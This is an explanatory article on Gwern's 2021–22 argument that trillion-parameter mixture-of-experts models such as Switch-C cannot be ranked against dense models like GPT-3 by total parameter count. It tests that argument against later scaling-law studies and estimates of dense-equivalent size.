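# Gwern's 2021 case against trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts claims, and how it held up

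## What did it mean in 2021 to say that a model had a trillion parameters?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and their count is the usual way to state a model's size. In January 2021, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021), a paper from Google, described a model with about 1.6 trillion parameters. That was nine times as many as GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had set the standard the year before. A few months later, the Chinese model Wu Dao 2.0 had slightly more. Both new models were mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which only a small part of the network runs on any one token. GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses nearly all its parameters on every token. Gwern Branwen, a writer who posts on the Reddit forum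 r/mlscaling, argued that because of this difference the MoE models' parameter counts could not be compared with GPT-3's.

### Parameters and computation in a dense model

GPT-3 did much to make the parameter count a public yardstick. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2, and worked in much the same way. Yet GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 mostly could not. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. One of them compared the steadiness of the trend to "a law of physics". *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, included a chart in which accuracy, averaged over 42 benchmarks,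 rose with the number of parameters. A reader could easily conclude from that chart that more parameters meant a better model.

Measurements supported the idea. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many Transformers, the network design behind GPT-3 and its rivals, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss, its error in predicting text. With enough data and training, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling N multiplied the loss by about 0.95. If the trend is extended from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's, the loss falls by about 30%.

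In a dense model N also gives the amount of computation, and this is the part that matters most for what follows. Nearly all the parameters are entries in matrices. To process a token, the network turns it into a vector (a list of numbers) and multiplies that vector by one matrix after another. Each entry takes part in one multiplication and one addition. If a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, a forward pass, meaning one run of the network over a token, costs about two FLOPs per parameter. The fuller formula that Kaplan and colleagues give is

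C ≈ 2N + 2 × (layers) × (context length) × (vector length)

The second term is the compute needed to relate the token to the rest of the context. It is small when the model's vectors are much longer than a twelfth of the context length, as they are in most large models. Training adds a backward pass, which takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, bringing the total to about 6N FLOPs per token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) still gives 2N for the forward pass when N is large.

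For GPT-3 the rule gives 350 billion FLOPs per token, over a hundred times GPT-2's figure. People could therefore estimate how much arithmetic a dense model did on each token from its parameter count alone. If they also knew the number of training tokens, they could estimate how much computation was used in training.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A Transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, usually through two large matrices. An MoE model replaces some or all of the feed-forward layers with a collection of alternatives called experts, each a complete feed-forward network with its own parameters. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, and any division of labour among them comes from training.

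When a token arrives at such a layer, four things happen:

1. The router, a small matrix of its own, multiplies the token's vector x and produces one score hᵢ for each expert.
2. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ).
3. The k experts with the highest weights run on the token. The others do nothing for it.
4. The layer multiplies the output Eᵢ(x) of each chosen expert by its weight, adds the results, y = Σ pᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), and passes y on.

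Suppose there are four experts and the router gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.06 and 0.04. With k = 1, only the first expert runs, and the layer passes on 0.7 times its output. The next token may get different weights and go to the third expert. Earlier researchers thought k had to be at least two, because a router could hardly learn to choose without comparing experts. Fedus and colleagues set k to one, called this a "Switch" layer, and found that model quality did not suffer. Training can still adjust the router because the weight multiplies the expert's output.

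Doubling the number of experts doubles the parameters the layer has to store but hardly changes the work per token, because the same number of experts run and only the router's small matrix gets wider. So an MoE model needs two parameter counts, while a dense model needs one. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those used for a given token. Bajaj (2021) explains in *The Basics of Language Modeling with Transformers* that an MoE model uses as much computation as a dense model whose total parameter count equals the MoE model's active count.

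*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) described a 600-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, built at Google, that translated 100 languages into English. Every second feed-forward layer held 2,048 experts, of which at most two ran on each token. Going from 37.5 billion parameters to 600 billion, a factor of 16, increased the computing time for training only 3.6 times, from the equivalent of 6 years on a single core of Google's TPU chips to 22. A dense model 16 times larger would have needed about 16 times the arithmetic for the same training text. The group also tried a model with more than a trillion parameters, but the conference version of *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2021) omitted its results because training had not yet converged.

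*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* called GPT-3 the largest known "dense" language model. The word "dense" excluded mixture-of-experts models such as GShard, which came out in the same year as GPT-3 and had more than three times as many parameters.

Storing many experts is no use unless the router sends tokens to them. Lepikhin and colleagues note that a router without constraints tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the rest get little training. To counter this, both Google teams capped the number of tokens an expert may take from each batch. Tokens over the cap skip the experts and go on to the next layer unchanged, which typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens in the Switch experiments. Both teams also added a penalty to the training objective that is lowest when the router spreads tokens evenly. Without such measures, a large share of the parameters in a model's enormous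 total could contribute very little.

### The arithmetic of Switch-C

The headlines were about Switch-C, the largest Switch Transformer, with 1,571 billion parameters. One can calculate that figure from the dimensions in the paper. The vectors in Switch-C have 2,080 entries, and each expert consists of two matrices, one that expands the vector to 6,144 entries and one that brings it back to 2,080.

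- One expert: 2 × 2,080 × 6,144 ≈ 25.6 million parameters
- One layer of 2,048 experts: ≈ 52.3 billion
- Thirty such layers: ≈ 1,570 billion

Nearly all of Switch-C's 1.6 trillion parameters are in its experts. The paper lists 15 layers, and the model has two stacks, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. With 15 layers in each stack, the expert parameters add up to almost exactly the published total. With 15 layers overall, they would add up to only half of it.

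Switch-C runs one expert per layer for each token and leaves the other 2,047 idle. Over all 30 layers, the experts that run hold 30 × 25.6 million ≈ 767 million parameters, or 0.05% of the total. The attention layers, which have no experts and run in full, add about as many again by a similar calculation, and the routers add another 0.13 billion. That makes roughly 1.7 billion active parameters, about one in a thousand. This overstates what a single token uses, which is something like half of them, because an input token passes only through the encoder and an output token only through the decoder.

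The computation figures in the paper fit this count. Fedus and colleagues compared their models with T5, an earlier family of dense Google models, and gave the FLOPs that each spends on one sequence of text:

| Model | Type | Total parameters | FLOPs per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | Dense | 0.2 billion | 124 billion |
| Switch-Base | MoE | 7 billion | 124 billion |
| T5-XXL | Dense | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion |
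| Switch-XXL | MoE | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion |
| Switch-C | MoE | 1,571 billion | 890 billion |

Switch-C has 143 times as many parameters as T5-XXL and does about one seventh of the computation. If we shrink T5-XXL until it does as little work as Switch-C, we get a dense model of around 1.6 billion parameters, which agrees well with the 1.7 billion active parameters above. It is also close to the size of GPT-2. At two FLOPs per active parameter, Switch-C spends at most 3.4 billion FLOPs on a token, against GPT-3's 350 billion. So the model with nine times GPT-3's parameters did about a hundredth of GPT-3's arithmetic, or less. (This is a comparison of work done, and leaves open how good the results were.)

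The paper also describes Switch-XXL, which has a quarter of Switch-C's parameters but does seven times the computation, so which model is larger depends on whether one measures parameters or computation.

The total parameter count does indicate how much storage a model needs. At two bytes per parameter, Switch-C takes up about 3.1 terabytes, far more than one chip can hold, so its designers spread the experts over many chips. They split the work only by expert and never divided an individual matrix between chips. As a result, the model was much narrower and shallower than T5-XXL but had thousands of experts.

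### What the designers wanted and what the press reported

Fedus and colleagues were open about this and did not claim that their model amounted to nine times GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss depends on model size, data and computation, and Fedus and colleagues proposed a fourth quantity to vary: the number of parameters at constant FLOPs per example. They hypothesized that more parameters help even when the total computation stays the same. They asked whether the Switch Transformer was better just because of its sheer parameter count, and answered, "Yes, and by design!" In one sentence of the abstract, they describe both an "outrageous number of parameters" and a constant computational cost. They mainly compared Switch with dense models that did the same amount of computation, and Switch did better.

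Newspapers and newsletters that January mostly led with the number, though several qualified it. Synced's *Google Brain's Switch Transformer Language Model Packs 1.6-Trillion Parameters* (2021) called the count "whopping" and added that computational costs had stayed under control. Import AI (2021), a weekly newsletter, said Google had broken "the trillion-parameter ceiling" and also noted that the design holds computation constant. AI Business' *Google Brain unveils trillion-parameter AI language model, the largest yet* (2021) calculated that the model had nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, but warned that the architectures differed too much for a meaningful comparison. This warning, which appeared in the trade press within days, is close to the objection Gwern would make.

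Other outlets dropped the qualification or got it backwards. The Next Web's *Google's new trillion-parameter AI language model* rounded the size down to one trillion, almost six times GPT-3's "measly" 175 billion, and attributed the feat to squeezing in as much raw computing power as possible, which is close to the opposite of the truth for Switch-C. 80 Level's *Google Trains a Trillion-Parameter AI Language Model* described the number of parameters as the key to the power of a machine learning algorithm.

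For dense models, that had been a fair summary of the evidence. A reader who believed it and put 1,571 billion parameters into the formula of Kaplan and colleagues would have expected a loss about 15% below GPT-3's. The formula does not support that prediction, because it came from dense models, in which every added parameter also adds computation. A parameter count alone does not show whether a model is dense, but people were still ranking models by it at the end of the year. *Trillions of Parameters*, a look back at 2021 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, granted that there was "nothing magical about the number of zeros" but still gave the principle of the day as "Bigger is better".

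## What did Gwern say about these models, and what did it predict?

Between 2020 and 2022, Gwern argued that an MoE model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its ability, and came to think it was better to build larger dense models. Gwern also made the argument on r/mlscaling, but the statements here come from posts on Hacker News, LessWrong, the EA Forum and gwern.net.

### From GShard to Switch

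Gwern's earliest remark was fairly friendly to MoE. It came in a Hacker News discussion of the *GShard* paper, which Lepikhin and colleagues posted on 30 June 2020, a month after the GPT-3 paper. Gwern wrote that MoE might waste parameters and still be the most efficient way to turn FLOPs into ability. In an invented example, an MoE model stores 100 billion parameters, runs 2 billion of them on each token, and does as well as a dense model of 10 billion. It needs ten times the dense model's storage but only a fifth of its arithmetic. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of memory and computation.

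Another commenter defended the total parameter count as a fair measure of a model's size, comparing it to counting all of a brain's synapses even though many are inactive at any given moment. This is a reasonable definition of size, because an idle expert still stores information from training and may be used for the next token.

But people who ranked models by parameter count mostly wanted to know how capable the models were. For that purpose, an MoE model's total parameter count is comparable with a dense model's only if a stored parameter adds about as much capability in either design.

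Gwern denied this the following year. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, Sevilla and Villalobos (2021) asked readers of the forum LessWrong to help them add to the parameter counts they had collected for over a hundred notable machine learning systems. Gwern pointed out that GShard and Switch were visible outliers, and explained that MoE models use much "weaker" parameters than dense ones. Sevilla asked whether "weaker" meant that Switch stored its parameters at lower numerical precision, that many of them were missing from the network, or that they were inactive most of the time.

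Gwern replied that the issue was inactivity. A model might have 1.3 trillion parameters, but perhaps only 20 billion would compute anything for a given input, whereas nearly all of GPT-3's 175 billion could take part. These were rough figures from memory. Switch-C uses only about 1.7 billion parameters per input, so the guess of 20 billion was about twelve times too high, and the correct figure strengthens Gwern's point.

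Gwern recommended comparing models by FLOPs, and suggested a graph of training FLOPs per parameter. For each training token, this ratio would be about 6 for a dense model and less than 0.01 for Switch-C (6 × 1.7 billion / 1,571 billion). The same reasoning applies to embedding tables, which hold one vector for each word or category. Such a table may have billions of entries, but a system looks up only a few for each input.

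Gwern is right that an expert adds nothing for a token it doesn't process. Over a long text, however, the router sends tokens to many experts, and the average loss depends on all of them. An MoE parameter is therefore used less often than a dense one, but we can only find out how much less it contributes by measuring.

Gwern also suggested, based on the scaling curves, that Switch might be learning "qualitatively worse things". Splitting a network into modules might encourage redundancy and memorization, and so impede abstraction and meta-learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples. Gwern called this criticism "much more speculative" and doubted that translation researchers would care much about it.

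Other readers had similar suspicions to Gwern's about Wu Dao 2.0 in another LessWrong thread, *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announces 1,75 trillion parameters model* (2021), though much of the thread was hearsay. One had heard that the developers might be adding parameters in a way that was cheap to train but did not work very well. Someone joked about an arms race in parameter counts, which would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. A commenter who preferred to judge models by their loss still thought the count was somewhat useful as a sign of how much money and engineering skill a laboratory had.

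### The exchange on the EA Forum

Brains came up again on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, had written there about "biological anchors", a method that forecasts advanced AI partly by comparing model sizes with brain sizes. It treats a parameter as roughly equivalent to a synapse. A mouse has about 1 trillion synapses and a human about 100 trillion, so by this measure GPT-3 was somewhat smaller than a mouse brain. Switch-C would have been larger than a mouse brain, but Karnofsky excluded MoE models in a footnote without explaining why.

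A reader asked for Gwern's views after finding an abstract through the footnote. The abstract suggested that MoE could make models about 1,000 times larger with the same compute, which might bring the forecast dates much closer. On Karnofsky's scale this would be an enormous jump, because a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 would have 175 trillion parameters, more than a human brain. The reader also wondered whether the brain works in a similar way, with different areas for sight, hearing and memory.

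Karnofsky replied that the cost of training grows with roughly the square of a model's size. A hundred models, each a hundredth the size of one big model, therefore cost 100 × (1/100)² = 1/100 as much to train. Since a human brain is about 100 times the size of a mouse brain, one could think of an MoE model as an attempt to use 100 mouse brains in place of one human brain. It should be far cheaper and less capable.

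Gwern thought even this too generous. In Gwern's version, one mouse is an overworked manager who must email each job to one or two of 99 mouse employees, who have to finish it alone, immediately and without asking questions. In real brains, distant regions communicate through long-range connections while a person ponders. The experts in models like Switch are "firewalled" from each other, which is why they are efficient to run in parallel. Letting them combine more flexibly would lose much of that efficiency. Gwern concluded that MoE "as currently pursued" was a distraction, a way of imitating GPT-3 at a slightly lower price. Baidu's dense model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, looked "horrifically expensive" to Gwern but at least seemed to be reaching new territory. Baidu presented that model in December 2021, so Gwern's comment dates from then or later.

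The mouse office analogy exaggerates how isolated the experts are. In a Switch model, the attention layers let a token pick up information from tokens that other experts have processed. GPT-3 also makes a single pass over each token, so the lack of pondering is not specific to MoE. The objection still holds in that experts in the same layer cannot exchange information about a token.

Readers gave Gwern's opinion considerable weight. Karnofsky called the new version of the analogy better than the original. Another participant had gathered from r/mlscaling, Gwern's comments and various papers that MoE models "aren't that good", but admitted to not understanding the subject well and to "deferring to others like Gwern". This person also gave an independent argument that if MoE were anywhere near a 1,000-fold improvement, we would already have seen something dramatically better than GPT-3. That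 is a fair argument against a gain that large, but it would not rule out a gain of three or ten times.

### "Clickbait", and a forecast

In a 2022 LessWrong comment, Gwern wrote more bluntly that anyone who just wanted a big parameter count "to wave around" could use an MoE, like everyone else "optimizing for clickbait". Gwern added that n-grams, an old technique that predicts text from counts of short word sequences, would give an even bigger count. A table of them could have hundreds of trillions of parameters and still perform far worse than a neural network.

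Someone then asked about a recent Chinese MoE model with 174 trillion parameters, 96,000 experts and only three layers. By Karnofsky's measure, it was larger than a human brain. Gwern thought it was a technical demonstration, like training a trillion-parameter dense model for a few steps to show that the software works. A dense model's parameter count can also be misleading if the model isn't trained properly.

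The same comment also gave another reason to doubt MoE. Chinese laboratories had invested heavily in these models, yet nobody seemed to report much interesting output from them, while people who tinkered with the largest dense models kept discovering new abilities. One was "inner monologues", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Gwern suggested that MoE users might lack imagination, that interesting results might never have reached the papers or been translated, or that MoE models might be "just not that great". Gwern could not tell which explanation was right, so the lack of reported results was only weak evidence against the architecture.

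In May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern looked ahead to the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* and was more hopeful about MoE. Gwern thought such models "may finally start to be genuinely useful" for generalist systems like DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Running the same weights over video frames and Python code seemed wasteful, and a dense model of 100 billion parameters would be too slow to control a robot. Gwern still doubted that a router sending each token to a few separate sub-models was the right design, and later added notes on how this had turned out.

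Gwern also predicted that PaLM, Google's new dense model with 540 billion parameters, would be the "high-water mark" for dense parameter counts. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had just found that laboratories could get better results from the same amount of computation by training smaller models on more text. So by then, Gwern's preference for dense models did not imply that they should keep getting larger.

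### Four claims and how to test them

Gwern made four claims: that total parameter counts are not comparable, that computation is a better measure, that MoE favours memorization over abstraction, and that dense scaling was the better investment. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

To test whether total parameter counts are comparable, one can train a dense model and an MoE model with the same total on the same text. MoE parameters are weaker in Gwern's sense if the dense model reaches a clearly lower loss, but not if the losses match. Li, Lo and colleagues later proposed a stricter comparison in which both models also use the same amount of training compute. An MoE model does less work per token, so it must process more tokens to use the same compute, which means rereading some of the text if the amount is fixed. The MoE model might reach a lower loss than the dense model in this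 comparison even if it reached a higher loss in the first.

Computation is not a perfect measure for comparing dense and MoE models, since Fedus and colleagues had already found that Switch beat dense models that used the same number of FLOPs. But Gwern only needs computation to be less misleading than the total parameter count. We can test this by finding an MoE model's dense equivalent, the size of the dense model that performs as well under stated training conditions. Gwern is right if that size is usually close to the MoE model's active parameter count, and wrong if it is usually close to the total count that newspapers used.

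The suggestion about memorization can be tested by comparing an MoE model with a dense model that has the same loss. If Gwern is right, the MoE model should be relatively good at recalling facts and relatively bad at reasoning or learning from examples in the prompt. Equal performance on both would be evidence against the suggestion. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes a possible mechanism, although Gwern applies it to models in general. A model memorizes a huge number of facts first because they reduce the loss a lot, while reasoning only rarely helps predict the next token. A design with plenty of storage that takes little compute to use might stay in that phase for longer.

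The claim that dense scaling was the better investment is harder to test, because the answer depends on what a laboratory wants and what its hardware costs. The most direct evidence would come from dense and MoE models built with equal budgets at the largest scale. The designs that leading laboratories chose for their strongest models are also evidence, since those laboratories had money at stake. If MoE models did better, that would refute the claim as a general rule, but Gwern could still reply that "as currently pursued" referred only to designs like Switch. It would not refute the point about parameter counts, since Gwern's own remark from 2020 allows for a model that wastes parameters and is still the best use of the available FLOPs.

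In these statements, Gwern called MoE parameters weaker than dense ones but didn't estimate by how much, so a model like Switch-C could match a dense model of 5 billion or 50 billion parameters without contradicting the posts. Gwern also didn't set a date or a test for settling the dispute. The prediction in the 2022 essay covers two years, but "may finally start to be genuinely useful" is too vague to score strictly. The prediction about PaLM is much firmer, because a single larger dense Transformer would refute it.

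## How large a dense model does a mixture-of-experts model match?

Several groups have trained dense and MoE models side by side, so we can roughly estimate how much weaker MoE parameters are than dense ones. The estimates depend heavily on what the experimenters held equal. An MoE model usually compares well with a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token, but poorly with one that has the same number of parameters.

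### The first large comparisons

Fedus and colleagues trained their Switch models for as many steps as the dense T5 models. After 500,000 steps, Switch-C had a loss of 1.043, against 1.095 for T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters and uses seven times as much computation. The gap of 0.052 is as large as T5-XXL's improvement over its last 250,000 steps. Switch-C's real lead may be larger, because T5-XXL trained on an easier version of the data that contained duplicated passages.

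Measured by loss, Switch-C is equivalent to a dense model with more than 11 billion parameters. T5-Large, with 0.74 billion, had a loss of 1.350. If we continue the trend from T5-Large through T5-XXL, a dense model would need about 20 billion parameters to match Switch-C. This estimate extrapolates from two models and could easily be off by a factor of two, but even 40 billion is far below Switch-C's 1.6 trillion.

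Switch-XXL, which matches T5-XXL in computation, reached 1.008 with a quarter of Switch-C's parameters. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, it scored 89.6 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, compared with 87.7 for Switch-C. But on SuperGLUE, a collection of language understanding tests, it scored 87.5, below T5-XXL's 89.3, even though it was better at predicting text. Switch-XXL had trained on only about half as much text as the finished T5-XXL, so its architecture may not explain the whole shortfall.

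*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues at Meta, 2021) reports a cleaner experiment, which paired each of four MoE models with a dense model of the same depth and width. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens. Every second layer of the MoE models had 512 experts and ran two of them per token, so these models used about 20 to 30% more computation than their dense partners. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks in the zero-shot setting, where the model sees no worked examples.

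| Dense model | Accuracy | MoE partner (total parameters) | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 billion | 53.6 | 15 billion | 62.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.355 billion | 60.4 | 52 billion | 68.2 | 7.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 66.8 | 207 billion | 70.7 | 3.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 72.2 | 1,100 billion | 75.0 | 2.8 |

The MoE model wins every pairing, by less each time. In terms of computation, the saving fell from about fourfold to about twofold.

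In the same experiment, Meta's dense model with 13 billion parameters scored 74.2, while its MoE model with 15 billion total parameters, trained on the same amount of text, scored 62.4. Even the MoE model with 1.1 trillion parameters scored below the 76.9 of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, although GPT-3 used about 19 times as much training computation. On this evidence, Gwern was right that an MoE parameter is worth much less than a dense one.

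A mixture-of-experts model matches a smaller dense model, and how much smaller depends on the task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the 1.1-trillion-parameter model scored 78.6, almost level with the 78.9 of GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to, it scored 66.4, below the dense 13-billion-parameter model's 67.6. Its dense equivalent therefore ranges from under 13 billion parameters on WinoGrande to nearly 175 billion on HellaSwag.

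Fine-tuning lowered the 207-billion-parameter MoE model's HellaSwag score from 70.5 to 42.2, but raised its dense counterpart's from 58.4 to 74.1. Artetxe and colleagues used the same fine-tuning procedure for both kinds of model, and they thought a different one might suit MoE better. They also tested only one MoE design, with settings borrowed from GPT-3.

Google's GLaM used far more computation per token. The largest version described in *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022) has 1.2 trillion parameters, of which 96.6 billion are active for each token. It averaged 62.7 on 29 zero-shot tasks, against 56.9 for GPT-3, and needed about half as many FLOPs per token as GPT-3. When the prompt included a few examples, GLaM averaged 68.1 and GPT-3 averaged 65.2.

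GLaM was the first trillion-parameter MoE model with a good claim to beat GPT-3 across the board. But the comparison was not controlled, because GLaM trained on 600 billion tokens of carefully filtered text and GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of other text. After training on only 280 billion tokens, GLaM still beat GPT-3 in four of six settings, which removes the difference in the quantity of text but not in its quality. Du and colleagues also trained dense models on GLaM's data, the largest with 137 billion parameters. The MoE models did consistently better than dense models with similar computation per token. On language understanding tasks, MoE and dense models were about equal at small sizes and MoE pulled ahead at larger ones, the reverse of what Meta saw.

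### Does the advantage vanish in large models?

Whether the advantage shrinks or grows with size matters more for Gwern's case than any single score. Researchers usually approach such questions with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many smaller models and use to predict larger ones. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted one to 168 models trained at DeepMind:

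log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

Here L is the loss, N is the number of active parameters, and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off when the number is very large. For the best of three routing methods, a = −0.082, b = −0.108 and c = 0.009. The first two terms lower the loss as the model or the number of experts grows. The third term is positive and offsets some of that improvement, especially when N is large.

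We get the dense equivalent, which Clark and colleagues call the effective parameter count, by asking what size N̄ of dense model would have the same loss. The solution is

N̄ = N^(α(Ê)/α(E₀)) × (Ê/E₀)^(b/α(E₀)), where α(x) = a + c log x

and E₀ ≈ 1.85 is the value of Ê for a single expert. With 64 experts and the rounded coefficients above, the formula gives these results:

| Active parameters N | Dense equivalent N̄ | Ratio |
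|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.1 |
| 10 billion | 21 billion | 2.1 |
| 100 billion | 146 billion | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.0 |

Adding experts changes log L at a rate of b + c log N. This rate is negative for small models and reaches zero at N = 10^(−b/c), which Clark and colleagues put at 937 billion parameters. Beyond that size, adding experts would no longer reduce the loss. For the other two routing methods, the limits were only 85 billion and 83 billion.

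The result seemed to support Gwern's preference for dense models. By the formula, adding 64 experts to a model with GPT-3's amount of arithmetic per token would have been equivalent to adding only about a third more parameters. But the limits concern active parameters, and Switch-C had 1.7 billion, so the law did not imply that experts were useless in the models people were building. Clark and colleagues also trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size, and warned that the limit would probably rise with more text.

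Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) took up both points in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They varied the length of training, and they also varied the size of the experts. In earlier models each expert was as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues cut each expert into G smaller ones and ran G times as many, which leaves the number of active parameters unchanged but gives the router many more combinations to choose from. From over 100 training runs they obtained

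L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is now the total number of parameters, excluding embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. For MoE models, g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, a = 18.1 and α = 0.115. Going from G = 1 to G = 16 therefore shrinks the bracket from 20.2 to 18.5. That sounds like little, but because α is so small, one would have to double the total parameters to get the same reduction in loss.

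With the best choice of N, D and G for each budget, the formula predicts that MoE will outperform dense models at every size, with a lead that grows with the budget. Krajewski and colleagues calculate that a dense model needs 20 times as much computation to match an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs, and over 40 times beyond 10²⁵. They attribute the earlier result to undertraining. If models keep growing while the amount of text stays at 130 billion tokens, both kinds are undertrained, and Krajewski and colleagues argue that this hurts MoE more.

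The explanation is plausible, but their own coefficients don't reproduce it. The term for limited data is 30.8/D^0.147 for MoE and 26.7/D^0.127 for dense models, and the MoE term is smaller beyond about 1,300 tokens. By this formula, a very large MoE model should beat a very large dense one even on 130 billion tokens. The huge savings are also uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 3.7 billion total parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites a later study by Krajewski's group that went beyond 50 billion parameters and found that MoE could match or exceed dense models at comparable or lower active computation, a much more modest claim than fortyfold savings.

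Very small models provide better evidence that training length matters. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) compares dense and MoE models with 10 million active parameters. With 200 million training tokens, roughly what the Chinchilla study recommends for a dense model of that size, every MoE design did worse than the dense model. With 4 billion tokens, MoE did better. MoE models plausibly need more text because each expert sees only a fraction of it.

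### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The largest of the newer studies is *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Ling team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The team trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured "efficiency leverage", the computation a dense model needs divided by the computation an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. At a leverage of 3, the MoE model needs a third of the computation. When both models train on the same amount of text, leverage is also roughly the ratio of the dense equivalent's parameters to the MoE model's active parameters.

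Leverage depended mostly on the share of experts that were active. Tian and colleagues held the computation per token fixed and increased the pool from 2 experts to 256. The loss kept falling up to the sparsest design, in which 0.8% of the experts were active. Leverage also rose with the training budget, which contradicts the trend Clark and colleagues found, probably because Tian and colleagues gave larger models more text. Making the experts smaller reduced the loss up to a point and then increased it. The best expert size was larger when the router spread tokens unevenly.

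They then tested their formula, which implied a leverage of more than 7 for a model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters. They trained this model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta finished with a lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores. This is probably the most convincing comparison we have, because the group made the prediction before training and used the same data for both models. Ling-mini-beta is still small by current standards.

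The 17.5-billion-parameter MoE model therefore matched a dense model with slightly more than 6.1 billion parameters, a ratio of roughly three to one. For Switch-C, the ratio was about eighty to one. Much of the difference comes from Switch-C's extreme sparsity, and some from better design and longer training.

Total parameter count predicts loss well when MoE models are compared with each other. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) fits formulas to the loss of models trained on the same number of tokens. A formula that uses only the total count has a fit score of 0.926, and one that uses only the active count scores 0.641. A formula that uses the total count, the number of experts stored and the number that run scores 0.985. These results count against using active parameters as the sole measure of an MoE model. They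 don't make the totals comparable with those of dense models, because the total count can rank MoE models well even if each parameter is worth a third or a tenth of a dense one. The scores also depend on the sample. If the models differ mainly in how many experts they store, the active count varies little and can't predict much of the difference in loss.

When a dense model and an MoE have about the same total parameters and train on the same amount of text, the dense model does better, as in Meta's comparison of a 13-billion-parameter dense model with a 15-billion-parameter MoE. Li, Lo and colleagues made a stricter comparison that also equalized training computation, and found that the MoE can then do better. Someone with fixed memory and a fixed budget may therefore still prefer an MoE, even though each of its parameters contributes less.

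### The geometric-mean rule

A popular rule of thumb puts the dense equivalent at the geometric mean of the total and active parameters:

dense equivalent ≈ √(total × active)

For a model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, the geometric mean rule gives a dense equivalent of about 158 billion parameters. This is the midpoint between the two counts on a logarithmic scale.

None of the scaling laws above implies the rule. It makes the ratio of dense-equivalent to active parameters depend only on sparsity, but the measured ratio also changes with model size, amount of training and expert size. Still, the rule does better than one might expect. The Switch rows below come from comparing the published losses with the trend between T5-Large and T5-XXL. For Meta's model, GPT-3 substitutes for the missing dense models above 13 billion parameters.

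| Model | Total | Active | Geometric mean | Estimated dense equivalent | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-Base | 7 billion | 0.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Loss |
| Switch-Large | 26 billion | 0.7 billion | 4.4 billion | 4.6 billion | Loss |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 1.7 billion | 52 billion | about 20 billion | Loss, extrapolated |
| Meta's largest | 1,100 billion | 8.9 billion | 99 billion | 30 to 40 billion | Zero-shot accuracy |
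| DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.7 billion | about 7 billion | Benchmarks |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 billion | 0.85 billion | 3.9 billion | slightly over 6.1 billion | Loss and benchmarks |

The figures for DeepSeekMoE, an early model with fine-grained experts from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are as quoted by Tian and colleagues. The rule's estimate is about right for the smaller Switch models and DeepSeekMoE, two or three times too high for the trillion-parameter models of 2021, and too low for Ling-mini-beta.

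In Meta's data, the advantage of MoE models also depends heavily on the text or task used to measure it. For all four of Meta's MoE models, the rule implies a dense equivalent of 10 to 11 times the active parameters. On new text from the same sources as the training data, the saving in computation was 8 to 16 times, which agrees well with the rule. The saving was only 2 to 4 times on text from other sources, and about the same on the zero-shot tasks. So a model could match the rule's prediction in its training loss but fall well short of it in use.

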